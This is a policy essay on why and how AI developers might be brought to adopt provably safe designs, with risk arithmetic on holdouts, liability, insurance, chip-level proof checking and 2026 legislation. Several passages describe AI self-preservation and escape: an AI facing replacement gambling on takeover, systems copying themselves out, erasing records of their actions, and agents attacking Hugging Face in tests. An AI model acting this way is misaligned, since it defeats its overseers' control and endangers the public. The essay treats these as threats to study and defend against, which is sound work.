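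Loss of control could follow either the weakest-link or the best-shot rule. If nobody can stop a powerful AI that escapes, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. The forum post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* takes the weakest-link view that people are safe only if nobody can ever build a powerful AI that works against them. But if a strong, safe AI could defeat the escaped one, the safe AI's owner could protect everybody, and the other developers' choices would matter much less.

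These rules also affect how willing people are to contribute. Hirshleifer found that, compared with when efforts add up, people underinvest less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. People who neglect their stretch of the city wall are exposed along with everybody else, but they have little reason to build a wall if only the highest one counts and they expect a neighbour to build it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions. So if developers came to believe that one safe AI could protect the whole world, many might leave somebody else to build it.

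The weakest-link rule discourages free riding, but it requires a lot of trust. Suppose each party gives up 1 unit of value to contribute and receives 2 units if everyone contributes, but nothing otherwise. With two parties, contributing is worthwhile if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. With 20 parties acting independently, each of the other 19 must be about 96% likely to contribute.

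Cooperation is even harder when nobody knows how much protection is enough, as with AI. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), a laboratory experiment, found that this uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-link rule, where others can't make up for one person's low contribution.

Varian adds that the party with the least to gain from safety, relative to its cost, will determine the level of safety. With more parties, the most reluctant one is likely to care less about safety. The unilateralist's curse also gets worse as a group grows.

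### Three holdouts out of twenty

Suppose 20 developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that nobody can stop. The chance that all of them avoid it for ten years is 0.98^200, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 98%. If 17 of them adopt a perfectly safe design, the chance that the other three avoid a disaster over the same ten years is 0.98^30, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of disaster. With only one holdout, the chance of disaster is about 18%.

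In this example, the first developer to adopt lowers the ten-year risk by only 0.4 percentage points, while the last lowers it by 18, so early adopters have to wait for others to join before society gets much benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a careful developer pays for safety that mostly benefits society.

But early adoption raises the average wait for the first disaster from about 3 years with no adopters to 17 years with three holdouts. People could use that time to persuade the holdouts or build defences. If the disasters were serious but survivable, the expected number over ten years would fall from 4 to 0.6, the same 85% reduction as in the hospitals.

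These figures are based on three assumptions: each developer's risk is independent of the others', that risk stays the same every year, and the safe design never fails. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Ten-year risk if nobody adopts | Ten-year risk with three holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 98% | 45% |
| All unsafe systems share a flaw and fail together | 18% | 18% |
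| Everyone learns from the first failed attempt | 20% | 19% |
| The three holdouts each have a 5% yearly risk | 99% | 79% |
| The safe design has a 0.1% yearly risk | 98% | 54% |

If all unsafe systems would fail in the same year for the same reason, 20 of them are no more dangerous than one, and adoption does not reduce the risk until every party adopts. Real systems' failures are probably partly correlated, since developers use similar training methods.

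*Safety Cases* (2024) gives another reason to distrust the simple formula. If an AI tries to copy itself out of a company's computers and fails, the company will probably watch similar systems more closely, so later attempts are less likely to succeed. For the table, I assumed that one attempt in five succeeds and that the first failure leads every developer to fix the problem permanently.

Adoption then hardly changes the risk, because somebody's AI will almost certainly make a first attempt within ten years either way.

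*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives some reason to expect early takeover attempts that fail. It argues that an AI facing replacement within months may gamble on a takeover while it is still weaker than its defenders, because waiting would mean certain defeat. But developers can learn from these failures only if they recognise them, and OpenAI did not grasp the significance of its agents' behaviour before the Hugging Face attack.

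The holdouts may also be more dangerous than the average developer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that some actors tolerate more risk than others, or care more about profit and power than about harm to society. Those developers are the most likely to refuse a safe design. If each of the three holdouts has a 5% risk of causing a disaster each year, the chance of disaster over the decade is still 79%, even if everyone else adopts.

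### People who want the harm

These calculations assume that the holdouts want to avoid disaster, but Bengio expects some people to try to cause one. Asked why anyone would tell a computer to destroy humanity, he pointed to past genocides and wars. He also mentioned Chaos-GPT, an AI agent that somebody had given that instruction as a joke. In a later essay, Bengio added that a small minority might give an AI a drive to preserve itself because they value intelligence more than humanity.

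Even if very few people would give the order, someone is likely to give it when enough people have access. Suppose one person in ten million would give it, and 100 million people can use an AI capable of carrying it out. On average, ten of them would give the order, and the chance that nobody would is less than one in 10,000. If only 100,000 people had access, the chance that at least one would give it would be about 1%.

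A safe design can even help parties that do not adopt it. Bengio was confident that developers could build a superhuman question-answering system with no goals of its own, but warned that someone could easily write a program that queries it for ways to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT in 2023. Someone who obtained a copy of an honest predictor could do the same without the guardrail, and a more accurate predictor would produce better plans.

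A different design, proposed by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, faces the same difficulty. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Under certain assumptions, such a machine can be proved to benefit people and has no reason to resist being switched off. Russell calls this provably beneficial AI. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he supposes that researchers have overcome every technical obstacle to building it, then asks how to ensure that people deploy no other kind of AI.

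Russell is fairly hopeful about agreeing on standards, because one company's failure could damage a whole industry. He is less hopeful about enforcing them. A future "Dr. Evil" who wanted to take over the world could remove the safety features and end up destroying the world. Russell compares this to malicious software, which decades of effort have not eliminated. His lecture slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* end by describing misuse and overuse as "completely unsolved".

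He uses "overuse" to mean that people may let machines run so much of civilisation that they lose the ability to run it themselves. A provably beneficial AI might detect this and insist that people do more. But effort is tiring, and customers may prefer an AI that does slightly more for them than the safe one would. The holdouts would then be ordinary customers, and no single purchase would look dangerous. A specification that rules out sudden catastrophes would not prevent this gradual loss of ability.

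### Whether safe systems can stop unsafe ones

Adopters may be able to protect themselves without the holdouts' cooperation. In Hirshleifer's best-known example of the weakest link, each inhabitant of an island builds a dyke along part of the coast, and the sea floods everyone if it comes over the lowest dyke. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a careful inhabitant can also build a dyke along the border with a careless neighbour. On his square island with two inhabitants, the careful one then builds a dyke three sides long instead of two. At the same height, this costs 50% more, but the protection no longer depends on the neighbour.

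Verified infrastructure could be this kind of inner dyke. Goldhaber and Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe AI* that replacing vulnerable software and hardware with proven versions would leave criminals and rogue AIs fewer targets. Suppose a power grid has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker shut it down, and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If engineers remove 90 of the flaws, that chance is still 40%, and if they remove 99, it is 5%. Most of the benefit comes near the end, as it did with the 20 developers.

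The protection also has to cover everything that people need. A reader of *Provably Safe AI* objected that proving voting systems and markets secure would do nothing about a biological weapon designed by AI. Omohundro answered that securing such systems was only the first stage of a larger plan. A proof-checking DNA synthesiser would help at a later stage, but an attacker could look for an older machine without the check, so a few unprotected synthesisers could undo much of the benefit.

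LawZero's Scientist AI could also protect people by checking what other AI systems propose to do. This works only if those systems' owners install it, and a developer that refuses a safe design may well refuse the monitor too. Adopters could still use Scientist AI to look for weaknesses in their own defences. Bengio lists pathogen detection, cybersecurity and fraud tracking among the jobs that safe AI could do for defenders, but says he would not rely on this alone.

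Defence may also be much harder than attack. Bengio makes this point in reply to people who argue that if everyone had powerful AI, the good systems would win because there are more good people. He says a rogue AI could choose a weapon that favours the attacker, such as a biological one. It could prepare the weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders would have to find a cure as people died. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because they might infect their own side, but a rogue AI would not face that risk.

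But cheap attacks do not always succeed. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain or lose. If a unit costs the defender 10 and it would lose 1,000 in a successful attack, its ratio of cost to stakes is 1%. An attacker who pays only 1 per unit but would gain 50 has a ratio of 2%. Because the defender's ratio is lower, it can do just enough to make the attacker give up, even though each unit of its effort costs ten times as much. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 0.4, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.8%, and the defender has to spend as much as it can while the attacks continue. The same happens without any fall in cost if the attacker wants the harm badly enough.

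### Matching the holdouts' strategies

The most optimistic case for defence rests on what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that people with an aligned AI, meaning one that serves the people it works for, could use any plan that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. If those people control 85% of the world's computers, land and money, they should be able to keep about 85% of the influence over the future. A few holdouts would then gain only a small share.

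The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from proofs about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. Competition between many companies and governments is not such a game, so the proof does not apply to it. Christiano offered the assumption as a rough approximation, listed 11 ways it could fail, and suggested that researchers work on making it closer to true.

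Some strategies are useful only to the reckless side. An unaligned AI could threaten to start a pandemic that kills people but leaves computers running, and its opponents could not make an equivalent threat. Its opponents would also have to obey laws, agree among themselves and work out what they want. Critics of the assumption think these differences are too large for it to be a useful approximation.

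The safety tax is another problem because slightly slower growth can eventually erase a large head start. If adopters begin with 85% of resources and grow by 10% a year while holdouts grow by 15%, the holdouts catch up in 39 years. If powerful AI raises those rates to 50% and 100%, the holdouts catch up in six years. The assumption is therefore most likely to hold when safe designs are nearly as productive as unsafe ones, or when adopters use their early advantage to stop the holdouts.

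Adopters may not start ahead. Bengio agrees that many safe AIs should help against a rogue AI of comparable intelligence. He worries more that somebody will find a better algorithm, train it on the enormous computers that already exist, and produce a system far more capable than any other. If a holdout made that discovery, having many safe systems might not help much.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, well-behaved AI would fail to protect people in many scenarios, partly because attackers have an advantage, resources are short, and people may not trust good AI enough to let it act. The last problem is particularly difficult for provably safe designs, because a guardrail that blocks risky actions might stop a defender from shutting down a network that a rogue AI had taken over if hospitals also use it. An engineer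 could write an exception for emergencies, but would then have to specify what counts as one.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society will be enough. The options he considers workable are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AI that does not accept human correction. The second option would give up much of the control that provably safe AI is supposed to preserve.

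### Risky work that moves to the holdouts

So far, we have assumed that the three holdouts are as dangerous after the others adopt as they were before. But if safe systems refuse some jobs, customers may take those jobs to a developer whose system accepts them. In the example of 20 developers, suppose that all the risk comes from these jobs, that each developer starts with an equal share of them, and that a developer's yearly risk is proportional to the number it does.

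| Share of the refused jobs that moves to the three holdouts | Ten-year chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 91% |
| All | 99% |

If all the work that the 17 adopters refuse moves to the holdouts, the adopters will have given up business without making anyone safer. The extra income could also help the holdouts build stronger systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful AI in this way, though it adds that responsible developers may have better access to money and talent. If the adopters own most of the advanced chips, the holdouts may be unable to take on much of the work.

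How much work moves to other systems also depends on why the safe ones refuse it. A bank whose verified agent won't make unapproved payments is unlikely to switch to one that will, since the bank wants that limit. A company that wants an agent to run its research without supervision has much more reason to switch. Adopters could keep more work like the company's by improving the safe design, which would reduce the danger from holdouts without any contact with them.

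### Protection that encourages risk

Adopters may also take greater risks because they feel protected. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy designed a miner's lamp with a wire gauze around the flame, which kept it from igniting the gas in coal mines. Mine owners then sent men into gassy seams that had been too dangerous to work. A parliamentary committee later counted 447 deaths in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it.

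That is a rise of 20%, but the mines were also producing more coal. If output had doubled, deaths per ton would have fallen by 40%. The lamps were imperfect too, since a damaged gauze or a strong draught could let the flame escape. The figures therefore don't show that the lamp made mining more dangerous, though they do show that a safety device can fail to reduce total deaths.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman made a stronger claim about cars. He compared American road deaths after the federal safety rules of the 1960s with the number he projected from earlier trends, and concluded that the rules had not reduced the total. In his view, people in cars were better protected in a crash, but drivers had become less careful, which led to more crashes and more pedestrian deaths.

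Critics replied that his data mixed cars with vehicles that the rules did not cover, and that reasonable changes to his statistical model made the rules look effective. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws and found that wearing belts saved lives overall, with no significant evidence that belted drivers put other people in more danger. Drivers may offset some of the safety gain by driving less carefully, but the evidence that they offset all of it is weak.

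*AI Safety* (2024) describes a more troubling possibility: a safety measure that prevents small failures could allow an AI to become much more powerful before it finally fails. The measure would act like chalk for a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. She is better off falling from four feet than from higher up, but chalk improves her grip, so it lets her climb to a height where the fall could kill her.

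The argument that a safety measure can do harm by encouraging developers to build more dangerous AI assumes that disaster is inevitable. The measure may prevent disaster if it gives developers a good chance of building advanced AI safely, or time to find stronger protection. A proof that holds at every level of capability would remove the problem, while one that covers only today's systems could make it worse by persuading a developer to build stronger ones. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to make each guarantee expire would help because the developer would have to prove the system safe again before making it more capable.

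Drivers and mine owners could also see the protection they were relying on, and coal miners knew which seam they were entering. But when a developer starts to run its AI with less supervision because of a proof, the other parties at risk may not know, so they can't take more care in response.

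## Whether adoption can be required or enforced

In a 2019 New York Times op-ed, Russell wrote that finding a way to build provably safe AI could take a decade, and that even then "regulations will be required" to get such systems adopted and the others retired. He thought this had to happen before machines surpassed people in the areas that matter.

Retiring unproven systems would be the harder part. The seat-belt rules applied to new cars and the helmet rule to new players, so cars without belts and players without helmets disappeared gradually. There might not be enough time to phase out a dangerous AI model the same way.

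### Approval before use

Tegmark and Omohundro want potentially harmful AI to need approval before use, as medicines do. Drug companies spend heavily on clinical trials because they can't sell their drugs without them, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect a similar rule to bring large investments in AI safety. Tegmark later proposed similar national standards.

Licensing mainly helps when developers refuse because of rivalry, since every competitor in the country faces the same delay. It also helps when a developer is overconfident, because the developer can no longer proceed on its own faith in its system. But a licence required only for sale would not have covered the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Licensing would also have to apply to training and internal use.

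The regulator also needs a limit on acceptable risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a limit set during the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Calculations put the real risk below that, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar limit on the risk of losing control of AI, but fear that governments in a race would accept a risk above 10%.

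Testing could hardly show that a system meets Compton's limit. After n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it meets the limit, they would need a million flawless trials, all as demanding as real use. A strict numerical limit could therefore favour formal proofs even if lawmakers never mentioned them.

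A proof would still need a very accurate world model. For the painkiller pump's yearly risk to stay below three in a million, the chance that the model is wrong at any one of the pump's minute-by-minute decisions would have to be below about six in a trillion. No theorem can establish that figure, so the regulator would have to judge the evidence about cartridges and nurses.

Developers will want a say in the rules. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, another page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a plan is worthless if it fails when the head of an AI company objects. Even an executive willing to stop could do little, because investors might replace him or another company might carry on. The page advises governments to consult experts on chips, data centres and monitoring instead of AI executives. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt rather than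 licensing, but their warning applies to both. A regulator that lets developers write the safety specification may end up with one that their products already meet.

### Liability and insurance

Liability lets the developer choose the design but makes it pay for any harm that results. The regulator doesn't need to know which design is safest, and a developer that distrusts one proof can look for something better. But a bankrupt company can't pay, which is why the company in the earlier example accepted a risk of up to 20%, compared with 4.3% for a government.

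Compulsory insurance could close this gap. Suppose the company has to insure against the full loss of 1,000, and the insurer charges the expected payout. At a risk of 5%, the premium is 50, which eliminates the unsafe system's advantage over the safe one. The company's limit falls to 4.3%, the same as the government's. The premium also depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the company's, which helps if the company is overconfident. An insurer could charge less to cover a system if it trusted the proof that the system was safe.

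But insurers would have to agree on the risk. Tegmark's estimate of 90% would make the premium 9,000 times as high as Ball's estimate of 0.01% would. No insurer could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, so insurance suits smaller disasters better.

Insurers can also spread a private standard. According to the historian Niall Ferguson in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), building codes, insurance requirements and retailers' policies in the 1890s incorporated the standards of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation. This made certification a market requirement in practice, because a manufacturer that refused it would have trouble selling its products.

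Ferguson also mentions the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He quotes Andy Hall, who says such systems need independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and support from regulators, insurers or courts.

This could work well for something like the pump. If insurers refused to cover hospitals whose pumps lacked a proof, most hospitals would buy pumps that had one, whatever they thought of formal methods. Overdoses are also common enough for insurers to find out whether the proof helps. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. And a developer that uses its most powerful model only in its own offices has no retailer to satisfy.

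Courts and insurers also have to know whose AI did the damage. Omohundro argues in *Regulating AGI* that liability will fail once AI can hide its origins. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can retrain a copy on a consumer graphics card. A capable system might also erase the records of what it did or make somebody else look responsible.

He suggests attaching a signed history to each model, as some cameras sign photographs to show that nobody has altered them. Cloud companies would record a digital fingerprint of every model built on their servers, and social networks, software suppliers and drone makers would reject any model without a valid history. This would help courts find the developer responsible for harm, but only where companies check the records. Omohundro would rather prevent harm than trace it.

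### The price of computing power

Governments can also change what it costs to develop AI, for example by taxing or subsidising chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how this would affect safety. In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

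safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. "Safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. A disaster harms all the developers.

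If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so expansion makes it less safe when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer under exactly this condition. The table assumes that α and β are both 0.5 and that the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster.

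| θ | Chance of avoiding disaster after doubling both kinds of spending | Effect of more expensive computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | Less safety |
| 1 | 90% | No change |
| 2 | 86.4% | More safety |

So a tax on chips would help as long as safety gets much harder as AI improves. Provably safe designs might reduce θ, because a proof method that works for a small system might also work for a large one. If θ fell far enough, the tax would do harm by making developers buy less safety.

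Subsidies for individual developers are riskier. Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halved the price of computing power for one of them. When θ was high, helping the trailing developer lowered safety because closer competition led both to cut corners on safety. Helping the leader was better, though at the highest values of θ helping neither was best. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the trailing developer was better than helping the leader, because a wider gap would have led the trailing developer to cut corners.

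A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The subsidy leaves rivals practically unable to compete, so the developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also values higher performance for its own sake, it may keep pursuing it. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, and the large one would create the concentration of power that Howard fears.

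Even subsidising the more careful developer can backfire. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to a developer that thinks safety is difficult if its rival thinks it is trivial. But if their views differ only somewhat, subsidising the more careful one often makes a disaster more likely.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them. Their model also assumes that every developer wants to win the race, so it gives little reason to oppose public funding for LawZero, which isn't racing. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research look at discounts for developers that commit to a level of safety. Cheap computing power for systems proven safe would reward adoption much more directly than a general change in price.

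### Firms that pay for part of the damage

A government could instead tax the use of unproven AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a reason to do so, using a model of an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Waiting has a benefit because each year without a disaster makes everyone more confident that none will come.

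Firms adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. In one illustration, the possible damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times output, but firms count only the square root of that multiple. When society should allow the technology only in sectors with damage of up to twice output, firms are already using it in sectors with damage of up to four times output, so they have adopted it in 75% of sectors instead of 25%.

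The best pace of adoption can be very slow. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, which starts with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take nearly 60 if the technology improves faster, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage. These figures depend on rough guesses about the danger, but firms adopt too early whenever they ignore part of the damage.

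A tax equal to the expected damage that firms ignore would make them take it into account, but each sector would need its own rate, and regulators may not know enough to set it. A single rate works only if firms have the most to lose in the sectors where the technology is most dangerous to society. This condition can fail. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that in such cases, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can be better than not regulating it.

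Both the tax and the ban could reward provably safe AI. If a proof halved the expected damage, the developer could pay half the tax, and a strong enough proof could exempt a system from the ban. A proof would then be valuable even to a company that cared only about profit.

### Chips that refuse unproven code

Taxes and licences work only if people comply or courts punish those who don't. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, hardware would enforce the rules. Society would agree on safety standards and write them as formal specifications. The law would then require every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in a checker that rejects any program without a valid proof that it meets the specifications. Sensors would monitor for tampering, and a chip that detected it could delete its cryptographic keys.

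Protection would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then extend to AI chips, the factories that make them and those factories' suppliers. Unlike a licence to sell, it would cover a developer's internal tests. It could also stop people who want to cause harm, if they needed the protected hardware.

Besides adding a proof checker, chip makers would need a mathematical model of every physical attack the chip must resist, which Tegmark and Omohundro list as an unsolved research problem. They would also need to trust their factories. In one attack that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, a hidden component gradually charges up when a program uses a rare instruction, then opens a back door. The chip's self-protection also creates a risk, because an attacker could deliberately set off the tamper sensors to disable a hospital's computers.

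Chips already in use would remain outside the scheme. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and all new chips are compliant. After five years, the old chips would provide only about 3% of the total, but they could still run any AI they can run today. Better algorithms might let them run more dangerous AI.

Even finding the chips is difficult. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings in December about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known of any diversion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more modest change to the chips' built-in software so that the chips report their location. That could expose smuggling, but it would not control what the chips run.

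To deal with uncontrolled chips, Omohundro proposes guarding the equipment AI acts through, such as drones and DNA synthesisers. This would protect only the equipment that people had upgraded, and it would do little to stop an AI from breaking into unprotected computers or persuading people to act for it.

Whoever can change the specification controls every compliant chip. The nuclear launch codes showed that a lock does little to stop the people who hold its key. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "metacontracts", formal rules for changing the other rules, which could require a vote. Suppose five bodies hold keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving a harmful change. If any one of them could make the change alone, it would go through 41% of the time. If at least three had to agree, it would go through about 0.9% of the time.

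Requiring all five bodies to approve would make a harmful change almost impossible. But if each body also had a 10% chance of rejecting an urgent correction, the correction would fail 41% of the time. Requiring three votes out of five makes both kinds of mistake rare, as long as the bodies are independent, which five agencies of one government probably would not be.

### Treaties and the threat of sabotage

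One government's rules can't bind a foreign developer, so states would need an agreement. Suppose two states promise to run only AI with a proof that it cannot copy itself to outside computers. Omohundro points out that each can check the other's proof on its own machines, without trusting the other state or its hardware.

But the proof covers only the system that a country declares. Inspectors would still have to find every large data centre and confirm which program its chips were running. Compliant chips could help confirm the program if both countries trusted the factory that made them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether it followed the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Both countries would have to trust the inspector, and a complex AI is much harder to trust than a proof checker of a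 few hundred lines.

Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They rely on the threat of sabotage instead. A state that races toward superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the AI and can dominate them if it keeps control, so its rivals have reason to disable the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists.

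A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training. It could then use cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and in the worst case bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical, since burying a large data centre would take several extra years and saboteurs could strike during construction. To prevent a wider war, they want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

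The threat could influence even a government that sees no danger in its own AI. In the earlier example, such a government values the unsafe system at 150 and the safe one at 100. If it thinks the chance that rivals will destroy the unsafe project is above one in three, the safe system becomes the better choice.

The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to make their AI provably safe only if rivals would leave a safe project alone. A proof that a superintelligence can't escape removes the fear that its owner will lose control of it, but may increase the fear of what the owner will do with it. To protect the project from sabotage, the specification would also have to rule out using the AI to dominate other states, and few governments would accept that restriction. Deterrence may therefore delay the most powerful AI without giving anyone much reason to make it provably safe.

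The standoff could also lead to war between nuclear powers, especially if one side mistakes an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project. And it depends on projects being large enough to find. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will push states toward inspections.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has few binding federal rules for advanced AI. Ferguson notes that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump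 AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But Hashim and colleagues think the administration's approach already amounts to licensing in practice.

In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord behind these deadlines is not binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted.

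California, New York and Illinois have gone further, passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, but it would also have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

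By December, members of Congress had put forward three other proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
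| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro want. It would require tests before a company used a model internally, so it would cover situations like OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The regulator could, in principle, set a standard so strict that only a formal proof would satisfy it. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the act would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in March 2027, developers would have until September 2028 to comply, and they might replace their leading models several times before then.

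The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, but has postponed much of it. Rules for many high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which would probably include the painkiller pump, from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only give Brussels more time. She also believes that the act already demands too much of high-risk systems.

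One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

Most of these American measures call for disclosure, testing or outside review, which developers can provide without a formal proof. Europe's AI Act presumes that a system complies with the law if it meets an official European standard. A standard that accepted formal proofs as evidence of safety would give developers a clearer commercial reason to produce them. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one official standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.
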